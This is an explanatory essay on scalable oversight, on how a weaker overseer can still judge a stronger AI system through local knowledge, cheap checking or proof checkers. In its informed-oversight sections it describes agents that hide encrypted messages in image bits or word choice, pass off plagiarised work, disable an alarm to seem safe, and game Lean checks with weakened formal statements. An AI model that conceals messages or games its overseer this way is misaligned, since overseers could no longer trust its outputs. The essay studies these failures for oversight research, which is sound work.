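# When an overseer needs only a local knowledge advantage over the system it checks

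## What is a local knowledge advantage?

An overseer is the person or model that decides whether an AI system's output is acceptable. It has a local knowledge advantage when, on one specific question, it has information or a test that separates good answers from bad ones, even if the system is far more capable in general. Suppose an AI system keeps a small firm's books, working from the invoices, and a clerk signs them off. The clerk is a worse accountant than the system, so she can do little but trust it on whether the firm has spread the cost of its delivery van over the right number of years. But the books also record a payment of £4,150 to a supplier, which must match the bank statement. The clerk has the statement, which the system has never seen, and it shows £4,510. She can therefore tell that the entry is wrong without knowing any more accounting.

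Her general ability was the same for both questions, but the bank statement answered only the one about the payment. It would not have shown her whether the system had filed that payment under the right heading. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) makes a similar distinction by giving a model one rating for general ability and separate ratings for its skill at particular oversight tasks, such as spotting a fault that another model has hidden in a program. A local knowledge advantage is narrower than skill at a task, because those ratings average over many rounds and the bank statement bears on one line of the books.

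### Why the overseer's judgment matters

Most of the AI systems discussed here are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce text of their own. Developers then train them further by having a person or a program score their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. When people give the scores, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) described as the main way of steering the models of that time. For mathematics and code, a program can often score an answer by comparing it with a known solution or running tests. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), the two dominant forms of supervision where no such check exists are preferences, where a judge picks the better of two answers, and rubrics, where a judge goes through a list of criteria. People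 still do some of this work. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 that it engages workers for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing.

A mistaken verdict goes straight into the score. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, write the rubric method as a formula. A judge model marks each criterion $j$ as met ($V_j = 1$) or not met ($V_j = 0$), each criterion has a weight $w_j$, which is negative for faults, and the reward is

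$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j V_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}.$$

A rubric for a medical question might give 5 points for sending the patient to a doctor, 3 for asking about other medicines and minus 4 for recommending an unsafe dose. An answer that sends the patient to a doctor but also recommends the unsafe dose should earn (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. If the judge misses the unsafe dose, the answer earns 5/8, or 0.625, and goes into training as a fairly good answer. The harm from such errors varies. Plesner and colleagues found that very weak judges could damage training, but that the judge that agreed most closely with an expensive reference judge did not always produce the best model.

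Judging continues after training ends. Someone who asks a chatbot a question at work has to decide whether to act on the answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses this situation. In software, another model increasingly makes this decision. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that AI systems quickly produce more code than people can thoroughly oversee. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that a model reviewed every proposed change to OpenAI's internal code.

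All of this depends on a judge who can tell good output from bad. Burns and colleagues imagine a system that writes a million lines of complicated code. Human reviewers could not reliably say whether the code did what the user wanted or was safe to run, but they would still have to give a verdict. Training would then reward whatever looked right to them and would not discourage flaws they missed. Researchers call the search for a remedy scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the ability to supervise models reliably in a way that keeps working after the models reach broadly human-level performance.

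### Where an advantage can come from

An overseer less capable than the system may still be able to obtain the fact that decides a particular answer. It can do this in four ways.

- Checking can be cheaper than producing. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and a moment to check, an example that Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives of tasks that are much easier to verify than to solve.
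- The overseer can hold information that the system lacks, as the clerk does with her bank statement.
- The system may be unable to predict which part of its work the overseer will check. In a protocol from *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a cheap screening model sends every answer it flags to a judge, and each unflagged answer also goes to the judge with a fixed probability.
- Another model can point out the flaw. A reviewer who would never have found a bug alone can often confirm it once somebody names the line, and McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models to do the naming.

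These advantages combine easily. A clerk who compares twenty randomly chosen entries with the bank statement relies on both surprise and private information. But with a sudoku or a bug report, the system may have access to everything the overseer has. The overseer's only advantage is then that it can determine whether this one answer is right, which it could not do for most of the system's output.

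"Local knowledge advantage" is a plain description of an idea that has no settled name in the literature. Wei's "asymmetry of verification" covers answers that take little effort to check. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, use "information asymmetry", but in their experiments the AI systems have the advantage, because they can read an article that the judge cannot. Zhang and colleagues take "prover" and "verifier" from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a prover with much more. Arbital's *Informed oversight* is about the related problem that even a smarter overseer can find it hard to reward a weaker agent correctly.

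The nearest published relative is probably *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), which starts from the fact that experts specialise ever more narrowly. On a hard case, no single doctor may be able to name the disease, but a cardiologist can rule out the heart condition on the list. Such verdicts are enough to measure a model's accuracy, even if nobody knows the right answer to any question. If each question has four options and a specialist rules out one of the three wrong ones, picked at random, a wrong answer from the model matches the ruled-out option one time in three, and a right answer never does. The model's error rate is therefore three times the share of its answers that match a ruled-out option.

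### Judges, critics, debaters and consultants

Experiments on oversight give the participants fixed roles. A judge is an overseer that reads an answer and any arguments about it, then gives a verdict. A critic is a model that looks for flaws in another model's answer and reports them to the judge. In a debate, two models argue against each other before the judge, usually for opposing answers. In consultancy, the comparison case for debate, a single model argues for an answer, and the judge may question it. Most experiments also include a baseline in which the judge answers without help. Zhang and colleagues point out that an ordinary conversation with a chatbot is close to consultancy, because the user hears from only one model.

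Researchers set up consultancy differently, which affects how much a win for debate shows. Kenton and colleagues assign the consultant the wrong answer half of the time. They mean this to imitate the worst case of human feedback, in which raters cannot tell right answers from wrong ones, and they concede that it probably makes consultancy easy to beat. They also test "open consultancy", where the consultant chooses its own side. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), the judge sees an answer that a stronger model has already given. Only the debate condition includes a critic, and no model is assigned an answer to defend in either condition.

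### Sandwiching

To test whether any of these arrangements works, researchers need an overseer who is weaker than the system and someone else who knows the right answers. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposes a design called "sandwiching" that supplies both. The model sits between two groups of people, one less capable than it at the task and one more capable. The less capable group tries to get the model to do the task well, and the more capable group's judgments are the standard to match. One of Cotra's examples is translation between English and French, where the overseers are fluent in one language and have at most a dictionary for the other.

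Bowman and colleagues turned the proposal into a procedure. The non-experts may use any method they like on the model, but they may not take help from the experts, including anything the experts wrote beforehand. They continue until they are convinced that the model performs well. The experts then examine the result and compare it with what careful expert supervision would have achieved. If it falls short, the researchers revise the oversight method and start again. The aim is a method that succeeds on the first attempt without expert correction, because no expert will be available to correct a system that outperforms every specialist. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies the same logic to users who cannot fully specify the software they want, and measures a method by the gap between results under non-expert and expert supervision.

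Researchers simplify this setup in practice. Bowman and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with known answers, so an answer key replaced the experts, and participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it. One task gave people five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which was too little time to read it through. Of the five participants on each task, the researchers left one out of the results because that person had outscored the model without help, and the setup requires participants who do worse than the model. Kenton and colleagues also replace the non-experts, using weaker language models, which makes experiments cheap enough to run thousands of them.

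A time limit or a hidden article is an artificial weakness, though, and may be easier to make up for than a real one. Someone who has not read a story can recognise the decisive passage on seeing it, but someone who cannot follow a proof may get nothing from being shown the decisive line. Kenton and colleagues argue that the gap between people and future systems will probably extend to reasoning and factual knowledge, and that experiments should include such gaps.

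### Two kinds of error

Experimenters who have the correct answers (the ground truth) can count a judge's mistakes. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct answers it rejects.

Take 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. A judge who accepts 90% of the correct answers and 30% of the wrong ones has a false rejection rate of 10% and a false acceptance rate of 30%. That judge accepts 720 correct answers and 60 wrong ones, 780 in all, so 7.7% of the accepted answers are wrong. Now suppose the wrong answers become more persuasive and the judge accepts 60% of them, with everything else as before. The judge accepts 840 answers, and 120 of those, or 14.3%, are wrong. In general, if a share $w$ of the answers is wrong, the false acceptance rate is $a$ and the false rejection rate is $r$, the share of wrong answers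 among those accepted is

$$\frac{wa}{wa + (1-w)(1-r)}.$$

Without a judge, 20% of the answers would be wrong, so even the judge who accepts 60% of the wrong ones helps somewhat. A judge who accepts 90% of both correct and wrong answers doesn't help, because 180 of the 900 accepted answers are wrong, which is still 20%. A judge helps only by accepting correct answers more often than wrong ones, and a local knowledge advantage is whatever lets the judge do that on the question at hand.

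A judge's overall accuracy can hide how many wrong answers the judge accepts. The judge who accepts 60% of the wrong answers gives the right verdict 800 times in 1,000 (720 correct answers accepted, 80 wrong ones rejected). Somebody who accepted every answer unread would also be right 800 times. The system's own error rate matters as well. If a better system gets only 50 answers in 1,000 wrong and the judge still accepts 60% of those, 30 of 885 accepted answers are wrong, or 3.4%. The user gets fewer errors than in either earlier case, although the judge is as likely to miss each error as in the worse one.

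False rejections matter too, since a judge could avoid every false acceptance by rejecting everything. Zhang and colleagues observe that adding checks makes a false claim less likely to be accepted but a true one more likely to be wrongly rejected. Suppose a reviewer wrongly fails a correct answer on one check in twenty, and a single failure is enough for rejection. A correct answer then passes ten independent checks with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

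Both rates are averages over some set of answers. A false acceptance rate of 30% could come from a judge who catches every arithmetic error and misses every invented citation. If the system drifted towards invented citations, that judge would soon accept nearly all of its errors. Zhang and colleagues instead set limits that hold for each claim separately. The review must accept a false claim with probability at most $\delta$, whatever strategy the model uses, and must accept a true claim from an honest model with probability at least $1-\gamma$.

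## Why does general strength not settle whether an overseer can judge?

An overseer can also be much stronger than the system it checks and still accept wrong answers. Suppose a language model writes short stories, and an experienced editor who reads and writes better than the model scores them, partly for originality. If the model rewords a story from an obscure novel, the editor may still give it full marks. The model can copy from a single book, but the editor would have to compare the story with every existing book to rule out copying.

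In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano named this difficulty the informed oversight problem and illustrated it with a system that has to draw an original picture. Training rewards the system, or agent, for whatever the overseer rates highly. This works if the overseer is better informed than the agent about what is good, as a generally smarter overseer would seem to be. But the agent is especially well informed about its own output, because it carried out the computation that produced it. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) add that simple rewording of a copied novel could defeat a text search, even though the copying would be obvious to anyone who compared the two novels side by side. The editor needs to know which book was copied, and would not learn that by having more literary skill.

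Christiano later rewrote the problem around an agent that defends a computer system from attackers. The overseer can watch everything the agent watches, but it may be unable to interpret the bits crossing an interface, and traffic that looks harmless can do a lot of damage. The agent may be able to interpret those bits because training has adjusted its parameters over a huge number of examples. The overseer could study the same examples but might not learn the same patterns.

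The agent can cause trouble without malice. The system's owner gives a high reward when there seems to have been no attack, so training favours any action that leaves the owner believing all is well, including disabling the alarm. Saying that the agent "knows" the alarm is off is shorthand. Taylor and colleagues say that a system has beliefs about a domain if it can make predictions or answer questions about it.

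### Puzzles that defeat a stronger overseer

Arbital reduces the problem to puzzles with a strong overseer and a weak agent. Unlike a finished sudoku, an unfinished one can be hard to check. Suppose a sudoku has many solutions, and the agent has to fill in some of the squares so that the puzzle can still be solved. The agent solves the whole puzzle and hands in part of its solution. The overseer sees only that part and has to decide whether the remaining squares can be filled in.

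A 4×4 grid shows the difficulty. Every row, column and 2×2 block must contain the digits 1 to 4. Suppose the agent writes 1 and 2 in the first two squares of the top row, and 3 in the third square of the row below. No digit repeats, so the grid looks fine at a glance. But the top row still needs a 3, and its two empty squares are in a block that already has one, so no solution exists. The overseer would notice this within seconds on such a small grid, but on a very large one it might find the contradiction only after a long search. Being able to solve the puzzle doesn't help the overseer much either, because its solution may differ from the agent's. An empty 4×4 grid has 288 solutions, and only 12 of them have 1, 2, 3, 4 as the top row. If the agent hands in that row, the overseer's own solution would match it one time in 24.

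Another puzzle uses a one-way function, which is easy to compute and practically impossible to run backwards. SHA-256, a standard example, turns any input into a string of 256 bits. Call the function $O$. The agent must output a string $y$ that equals $O(111x)$ for some $x$, where $111x$ is $x$ with three ones in front. The agent picks an $x$, say 80 bits long, and applies $O$ once. The overseer sees $y$, which looks like any other 256 bits, and has to check it by trying one $x$ after another. Trying all $2^{80}$ of them, or about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$, would take some 38,000 years at a trillion a second. In the meantime, the overseer has to give a correct string and a random one the same reward, so training can't favour the correct one.

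An overseer a thousand times faster would still need 38 years. But if the agent also provides $x$, the overseer can apply $O$ once and compare the result with $y$, which even an old phone could do. General strength is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for judging this answer.

Arbital also reverses the task, so that the agent must output a string that is *not* $O(111x)$ for any short $x$. An honest agent generates 256 random bits. A dishonest one picks a short $x$ at random and outputs $O(111x)$. The overseer can't tell the two strings apart, and this time there is no short proof the honest agent could give that its string is good. There is a short proof that the dishonest string is bad, but the dishonest agent has no reason to reveal it. A commenter on the page points out that realistic questions have many arguments on both sides, and asks how an overseer could draw out the negative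 ones.

Taylor and colleagues describe the same problem for an agent that makes pictures of cats. In a picture with no hidden message, the lowest-order bits are random. The agent could replace them with an encrypted message to a third party, and they would still look random. Without the private key, no overseer, however intelligent, has an effective way to tell the two kinds of picture apart.

### When the overseer's evidence is finer than the agent's

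Christiano also gave a condition under which oversight does work, which he called "adequate oversight". If the overseer is better informed than the agent, then predicting the overseer's estimate of an action's value is, for the agent, equivalent to predicting the value itself.

This follows from a standard fact about averages. Let $U(a)$ be the true value of an action $a$, let $X$ be the agent's evidence and $Y$ the overseer's. An overseer who reasons perfectly gives the reward $r(a) = E[U(a) \mid Y]$, the average value of $a$ over everything that $Y$ leaves open. The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward. Suppose $Y$ is at least as fine as $X$, meaning that $Y$ differs between any two situations in which $X$ differs. If the overseer and the agent also start from the same prior probabilities, then

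$$E[r(a) \mid X] = E\big[\,E[U(a) \mid Y]\,\big|\,X\big] = E[U(a) \mid X].$$

The action with the highest expected reward is then also the best one as far as the agent can tell.

A numerical example shows what goes wrong when the editor doesn't know the agent's source. The agent can write a plain story of its own, worth 5 points, or copy a polished one from a novel, worth 0. A polished original would be worth 8. The editor cannot tell polished originals from copies and believes that one polished story in four is a copy, so she gives each polished story 0.75 × 8 = 6 points. The agent copies because it earns 6 points for copying and only 5 for writing. If the editor knew which book the agent had drawn on, she would give the copy 0, and the agent would do better to write its own story. Without that knowledge, she could lower her mark for all polished stories to 4, but that would also discourage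 an agent that could write a polished original.

The calculation assumes an overseer with unlimited time to think. By that standard, the overseer in the one-way function puzzle has all the evidence it needs. The function is public, the overseer can see the string, and whether some $x$ produces it follows from the definition of $O$. A perfect reasoner would know the answer at once, but a real one would have to search. In his Alignment Newsletter, the researcher Rohin Shah gives this as the central problem in Christiano's rewrite: while computing an answer, the agent may come up with considerations that even a smarter overseer can't easily find.

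### Ascription universality

Christiano responded by looking for an overseer that knows everything the agent knows, including anything the agent worked out along the way. In *Towards formalizing universality* he tries to define this property, which he calls ascription universality. The overseer is a system that answers questions, and its answers count as its beliefs. The agent may answer dishonestly or not at all, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. For instance, one might infer from a chess program's moves that it expects Black to win from a certain position. The method of ascription must not supply knowledge that the agent lacks. As Shah explains, a program that answers "yes" to everything does not count as believing Fermat's Last Theorem.

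The overseer's beliefs then have to "epistemically dominate" the agent's. Write $E_1$ for the overseer's expectations, $E_2$ for those ascribed to the agent, and $E$ for those of an onlooker such as the developer. $E_1$ dominates $E_2$ if, for every bounded quantity $Q$ and every suitably simple property $\Phi$ of the two sets of beliefs,

$$E[Q \mid \Phi(E_1,E_2)] = E\big[E_1[Q] \mid \Phi(E_1,E_2)\big].$$

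Suppose $Q$ is 1 if some network traffic is an attack and 0 if it is not. The developer learns that the overseer puts the chance of an attack at 20% and the agent puts it at 90%. If the overseer dominates the agent, the developer should settle on 20%, because the overseer has already accounted for whatever made the agent so confident.

Christiano defines domination from an onlooker's point of view because no overseer could meet the more obvious standard of being more accurate about every quantity. Even learning a true fact shifts some beliefs in the wrong direction. He also gives up on a single overseer that dominates every computation, since some computation will always be more sophisticated. Instead, each computation gets an overseer only slightly more powerful than itself. He told a reader he was aiming for results in which a system with $k$ times the budget dominates another of the same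 design, for some constant $k$ above 1.

Shah sets out an argument for trusting the agent's choices when it has such an overseer. If the agent picks $a_1$ over $a_2$, then $a_1$ had the higher reward, so the overseer believes that $a_1$ is better. The developer trusts the overseer's beliefs over the agent's and her own, so she must believe it too. Shah notes that this argument assumes no situations unlike those in training arise, and that the definition allows arguments that convince for the wrong reasons.

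The standard is very demanding because training may have produced an agent whose methods work for reasons nobody has stated. The overseer can't ignore those methods, since their good record is a reason to trust them, so it has to understand everything they imply about the domain. Christiano imagines a program that makes predictions by simulating a room atom by atom. If Alice and Bob are in the room, the simulation contains a lot of information about them, and the overseer would have to work out which facts about atoms correspond to which facts about Alice. He worries much more about opaque computations that "just work" than about agents that reason their way to better methods.

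The definition requires some knowledge that has little to do with oversight. The overseer has to know every fact the onlooker knows, and a reader objected that this would include a random number the onlooker has just thought up. Christiano presented the definition as preliminary and expected it to change.

### A weaker, local requirement

The clerk with the bank statement doesn't come close to this standard, and she still catches the wrong payment. This suggests a weaker requirement. Let $S$ be the set of outputs among which the agent is choosing. For any two outputs $a$ and $b$ in $S$, the overseer's ratings must put them in the right order as far as the agent can tell:

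$$E[U(a) \mid X] > E[U(b) \mid X] \;\Rightarrow\; E[r(a) \mid X] > E[r(b) \mid X].$$

An agent that maximises its reward will then pick the best output in $S$, no matter how little the overseer knows about everything else. Christiano suggested something similar in another discussion of rewards, where he wrote that a reward might only have to capture people's preferences "for all that the agent can tell". With such a reward, if two outcomes earned the same expected reward, the agent could not predict which one people would prefer.

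The weaker requirement saves the overseer a lot of work. If the editor marks every story 3 points too high, the agent still makes the same choice. She needs to know whether the story is a copy, but she doesn't need to understand how the agent came to write it. She may not even have to score stories one at a time. Christiano recommends comparing two actions directly. In his example, someone estimates how happy Alice will be in a year if she drinks a cup of coffee, and how happy she will be if she doesn't. The difference between the two estimates will be mostly noise.

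The overseer might also get the missing information from the agent. Taylor and colleagues discuss Christiano's suggestion that the agent produce a report along with its action. If the agent writes a story, the report could list the works that the story copies from or refers to. But an agent that has copied loses points by admitting it. In *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, Saunders considers an agent that maximises the sum of the overseer's rating and a measure of how informative its explanation is. He finds that the two aims conflict whenever a good explanation would lower the rating. The comment on Arbital adds that such an agent would start choosing actions because there was a lot to explain about them.

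A more basic weakness is that the overseer may not know which distinctions matter, because $S$ contains everything the agent can produce, including things the overseer hasn't thought of. Suppose the agent can also write a polished original story with a message to a third party hidden in its choice of words. The editor, who now has her list of source books, finds no copying and gives it 8 points. The list that helped her tell the copied story from the plain one doesn't help her tell this story from a harmless one. Taylor and colleagues similarly find it unclear what kind of report would be open-ended enough to reveal plagiarism, hidden messages and "some third offence that we did not consider". Saunders, in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, proposes penalties scaled to the chance of detection, but the proposal depends on a known set of hints that always includes one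 that can expose the concealment.

Training makes this worse because it searches the agent's options for whatever earns a high rating. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper on using AI agents for safety research, argues that this pressure concentrates the agents' mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. It also predicts that the agents will make errors unlike human ones. If so, a reviewer who bases a checklist on human researchers' mistakes may be checking for the wrong things.

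### The dispute over how much the overseer must know

In forum discussions of Christiano's posts, one reader asked why the overseer couldn't give a low rating to any action whose rationale it didn't understand. The agent would then be no better than its overseer, but developers could strengthen both later. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and that such actions may be an important part of intelligent behaviour. An overseer that gave them low ratings would produce a less capable agent than developers with lower standards could build. By the time the overseer could understand those actions, there would be more sophisticated ones that it couldn't understand.

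The reader then suggested that the overseer could approve an action because it had visibly worked. Christiano answered that this brings back the original problem, since the agent may know why an action that looked successful was not. He also doubted that anyone could accept only actions they understand, because any real action has many consequences and the overseer will understand only some of them.

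The reader's proposal looks better for an overseer with a narrow task than Christiano's reply suggests. If the clerk refuses every payment she cannot match to the bank statement, she will refuse some correct ones, and somebody will have to check those by hand. The firm can probably accept that. But the policy is useless for deciding how to spread the cost of the van, where the system's work is valuable because it goes beyond what she can check.

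Another reader asked whether informed oversight amounts to reverse-engineering the agent, which would make it too slow to compete with ordinary training. Christiano said that the overseer needs to know only what facts the agent knows, not understand everything it does. His example was linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. The fitted model probably knows nothing that its user doesn't, even though fitting one is much easier than designing one by hand.

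They also disagreed about a process whose statements have been true wherever anyone has checked. It might be reliable in general, or only in the cases people can check. The reader thought the second possibility could end up almost 50% likely, too high for a scheme that relies on such judgments many times. Christiano asked where the figure came from, and said the second possibility becomes catastrophic only if the process is working to push the system off course. More checks of the same kind would not show which possibility is true. The process would pass every check under both, so even a thousand passes would leave their relative probabilities unchanged.

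Even an overseer that knew everything the agent knows could be fooled. A reader pointed out that training might favour a line of thought that has nothing to do with the overseer but happens to trigger a flaw in how the overseer evaluates answers. The agent would then have no deceptive plan for the overseer to discover. Christiano's definition can cover this case, but only if the overseer dominates the whole training process, not just the resulting agent. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, reached the same conclusion from a case in which a search for ways to deceive people might remain in the finished network only as something like a lookup table, to which nobody would ascribe beliefs.

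The local requirement concerns only how the overseer's ratings rank the outputs, so it applies whether the agent or the training process found the flaw. Experimenters who have the ground truth can test that ranking on the outputs they collect, without deciding what the agent believes.

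## When is checking an answer easier than producing it?

An overseer can rank answers correctly without being able to produce a good one. Suppose a delivery firm wants a round trip that visits each of 20 towns exactly once (a Hamiltonian cycle), and some pairs of towns have no direct road between them. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible orders, and a program that tried a billion a second would take almost two years to try them all. Cleverer methods are much faster on a map this small, but unless P = NP, no method is fast on every large map. (P = NP would mean that whenever solutions can be checked quickly, they can also be found quickly, which few computer scientists believe.) Checking a proposed trip is easy on any map. With 20 towns, a clerk ticks off each town and confirms that the 20 roads exist.

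A single language model can also be better at checking answers than producing them. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Pythia-1B, on graphs, which are sets of points connected by lines. They trained it to score a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point once and returns to the start, higher than an ordering of the points that was not one. On new graphs, it did so 99.3% of the time. But when they had the same model generate cycles, it never produced a correct one, even for the graphs it had trained on.

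The two results are compatible because the score measured a change in probability:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi$ give the model's probability of writing answer $y$ to question $x$ before and after training, and $\beta$ is a constant. Razin and colleagues prove that a model can score every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every wrong one even if training multiplies its chance of writing a correct answer by no more than $e^{\delta/\beta}$. If $\delta/\beta = 2$, that factor is about 7.4, so a model that started with a one-in-a-billion chance of writing a cycle would still almost never write one.

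Each test was a choice between two orderings, exactly one of them valid, which is easier than judging one ordering alone. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* that someone who can judge any single answer can also pick the right one from a list, by checking each in turn. The reverse doesn't hold, because someone choosing from the list already knows that one of its answers is right. The listed answers may also reveal which one is right. When they trained a model to choose between the two answers to each question in TruthfulQA v2, a test built around common misconceptions, it chose correctly 83% of the time without seeing the questions. A judge who usually prefers the better of two answers may therefore fail to notice when both are wrong.

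### Measuring the gap

The verifier-generator gap, which many papers call the generation-verification gap, measures how much checking adds. Take a model's answers to some set of questions and work out what share is correct. Then discard the answers that the verifier rejects and work out the share again. The gap is the accuracy after filtering minus the accuracy before. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, and the verifier has a false acceptance rate $a$ and a false rejection rate $r$, then

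$$\text{gap} = \frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)a} - p.$$

Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct ones and 20% of the wrong ones. It accepts 360 correct answers and 120 wrong ones, so 75% of the accepted answers are correct, compared with 40% of all answers, a gap of 35 percentage points. If a better model got 900 answers right, the same verifier would accept 810 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, and the gap would be under 8 points. A small gap can therefore mean that the verifier is poor or that the generator makes few errors.

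The 75% also leaves out the 520 answers that the verifier rejected, 40 of which were correct. The model could try those questions again, but how much this helps depends on how its errors are spread across the questions. If it has a 40% chance of answering each question correctly, it can keep trying until the verifier accepts an answer to every question, and 75% of the accepted answers will be correct. But suppose it always gets the same 400 questions right and the other 600 wrong, and the verifier judges each attempt independently. The verifier will eventually accept a wrong answer to each of the 600, and accuracy will fall back to 40%.

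Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, calculate the gap differently. They take the share of its own answers that a model judges correctly, by accepting right ones or rejecting wrong ones, and subtract the share it gets right. In the example, that is 84% minus 40%, or 44 points. By this measure, a verifier that rejected everything would have a gap of 20 points, because 60% of the answers are wrong, even though it would never let an answer through. When the answers come from users instead of the model, Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of a verifier that always gives the same verdict.

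### Proof checkers

The strongest case of easy checking is machine-checked mathematics. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems write proofs. Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe its design in *Lean* as a small trusted kernel that checks untrusted proofs. The kernel is a short program that confirms each step follows by fixed rules, wherever the proof came from. It doesn't have to discover the argument or represent why it works.

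On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large set of results from an unreleased model, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, and provided Lean versions of many of the proofs. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes the conjecture roughly as the claim that a problem about satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard, even if a poor approximation is enough. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reported the next day that the proof had a Lean certificate and that apparently no human had understood it yet. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years working towards a proof, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The Lean certificate gave mathematicians good grounds to accept the proof before they understood it.

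The results without Lean code were riskier. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of these "could have issues". According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, three papers had been retracted because of a sign error by 12 November, and none came with Lean code.

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement is the one they meant. Xena's example is a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem, the theorem that $a^n + b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for positive whole numbers when $n$ is at least 3. It looks right at first glance, but it is stated for natural numbers, which in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Someone would probably notice this mistake, because it makes the statement false and so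 impossible to prove.

A mistake in formalizing a statement is more dangerous when it makes the statement easier to prove. Karazoupis (2026) made such a mistake on purpose in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Karazoupis's version required only that the sum minus the target be 0, using a subtraction that gives 0 whenever the true result is negative. The primes 3 and 3 then work for every even number from 6 upwards, including 20. The proof of this altered statement passed all six kernel checks.

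Mismatches also occur without any trick. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem, according to the Xena blog, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For a paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem from 1960, the Lean code proves only a corollary. The blog's author expected the remaining results to pass inspection, but many had not yet been inspected.

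Sometimes only a specialist can see that a formal theorem falls short of the claim it is meant to prove. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, reviewed an OpenAI proof about a family of theories central to particle physics. They found that its formal theorem was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. They wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

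Reading a theorem's statement is usually far less work than reading its proof, but it can still take a lot of work. Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important definitions carefully, and thought that by far the best evidence that they were correct was that Axiom's code had proved the theorem. Running the kernel can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, and the same author could compile it only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

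A successful check in Lean also doesn't show that the written proof is correct. An AI system that translates a written proof into Lean may change the argument until it compiles. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean argument in OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved, provided its formal statement is right, but a mathematician who wants to learn why it is true cannot rely on the written argument without checking it.

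### When checking is the harder part

Chandak and colleagues work out when being able to solve a problem is enough to check answers to it. If a question has exactly one right answer, anyone who can solve it can check a proposed answer by comparing it with their own. Producing an answer is then at least as hard as checking one, and it can be much harder, since someone who can only check might have to go through every possible answer to find the right one.

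This comparison fails when a task has many right answers, as it did for the sudoku with 288 solutions. Producing an answer then gets easier. If one possible answer in ten is right, someone who guesses at random and checks each guess needs ten guesses on average. But checking may not get easier. Suppose the task is to draw two different graphs, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. Anyone can do this by giving one graph three lines and the other four. But the checker has to deal with whatever pair it receives, and two large graphs with equal numbers of points and lines can be hard to tell apart. The overseer could accept only pairs with different numbers of lines, but it would then reject some correct answers. Other tasks with many right answers are easy to check. If the task is to name an odd number, the checker only needs to look at the last digit.

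The graph task is also hard to check because the claim is that no suitable relabelling exists. Overseers often face claims like this. They can confirm that a map has a Hamiltonian cycle by checking one valid trip, but no single trip can show that the map has none. Occasionally there is a short proof, such as a town with only one road, but an overseer can't count on finding one. Similarly, one crash is enough to prove that a program has a bug, but even a thousand successful runs don't rule bugs out. If the inputs are random, those runs can only show that the program is unlikely to fail often. A reviewer who approves a program because it has no serious bugs is therefore accepting a claim that is hard to check. A kernel could check a formal proof that the program meets its specification, but someone would still have to get the specification right.

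In open-ended work, nobody has written down what counts as a good answer, and this is a problem even in mathematics. *Flood and Harvest* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a short script to produce and verify an equation that contains the golden ratio, the gamma function and the Riemann zeta function, but amounts to 1 + 1 = 2. A proof checker accepts it just as it would accept an important theorem.

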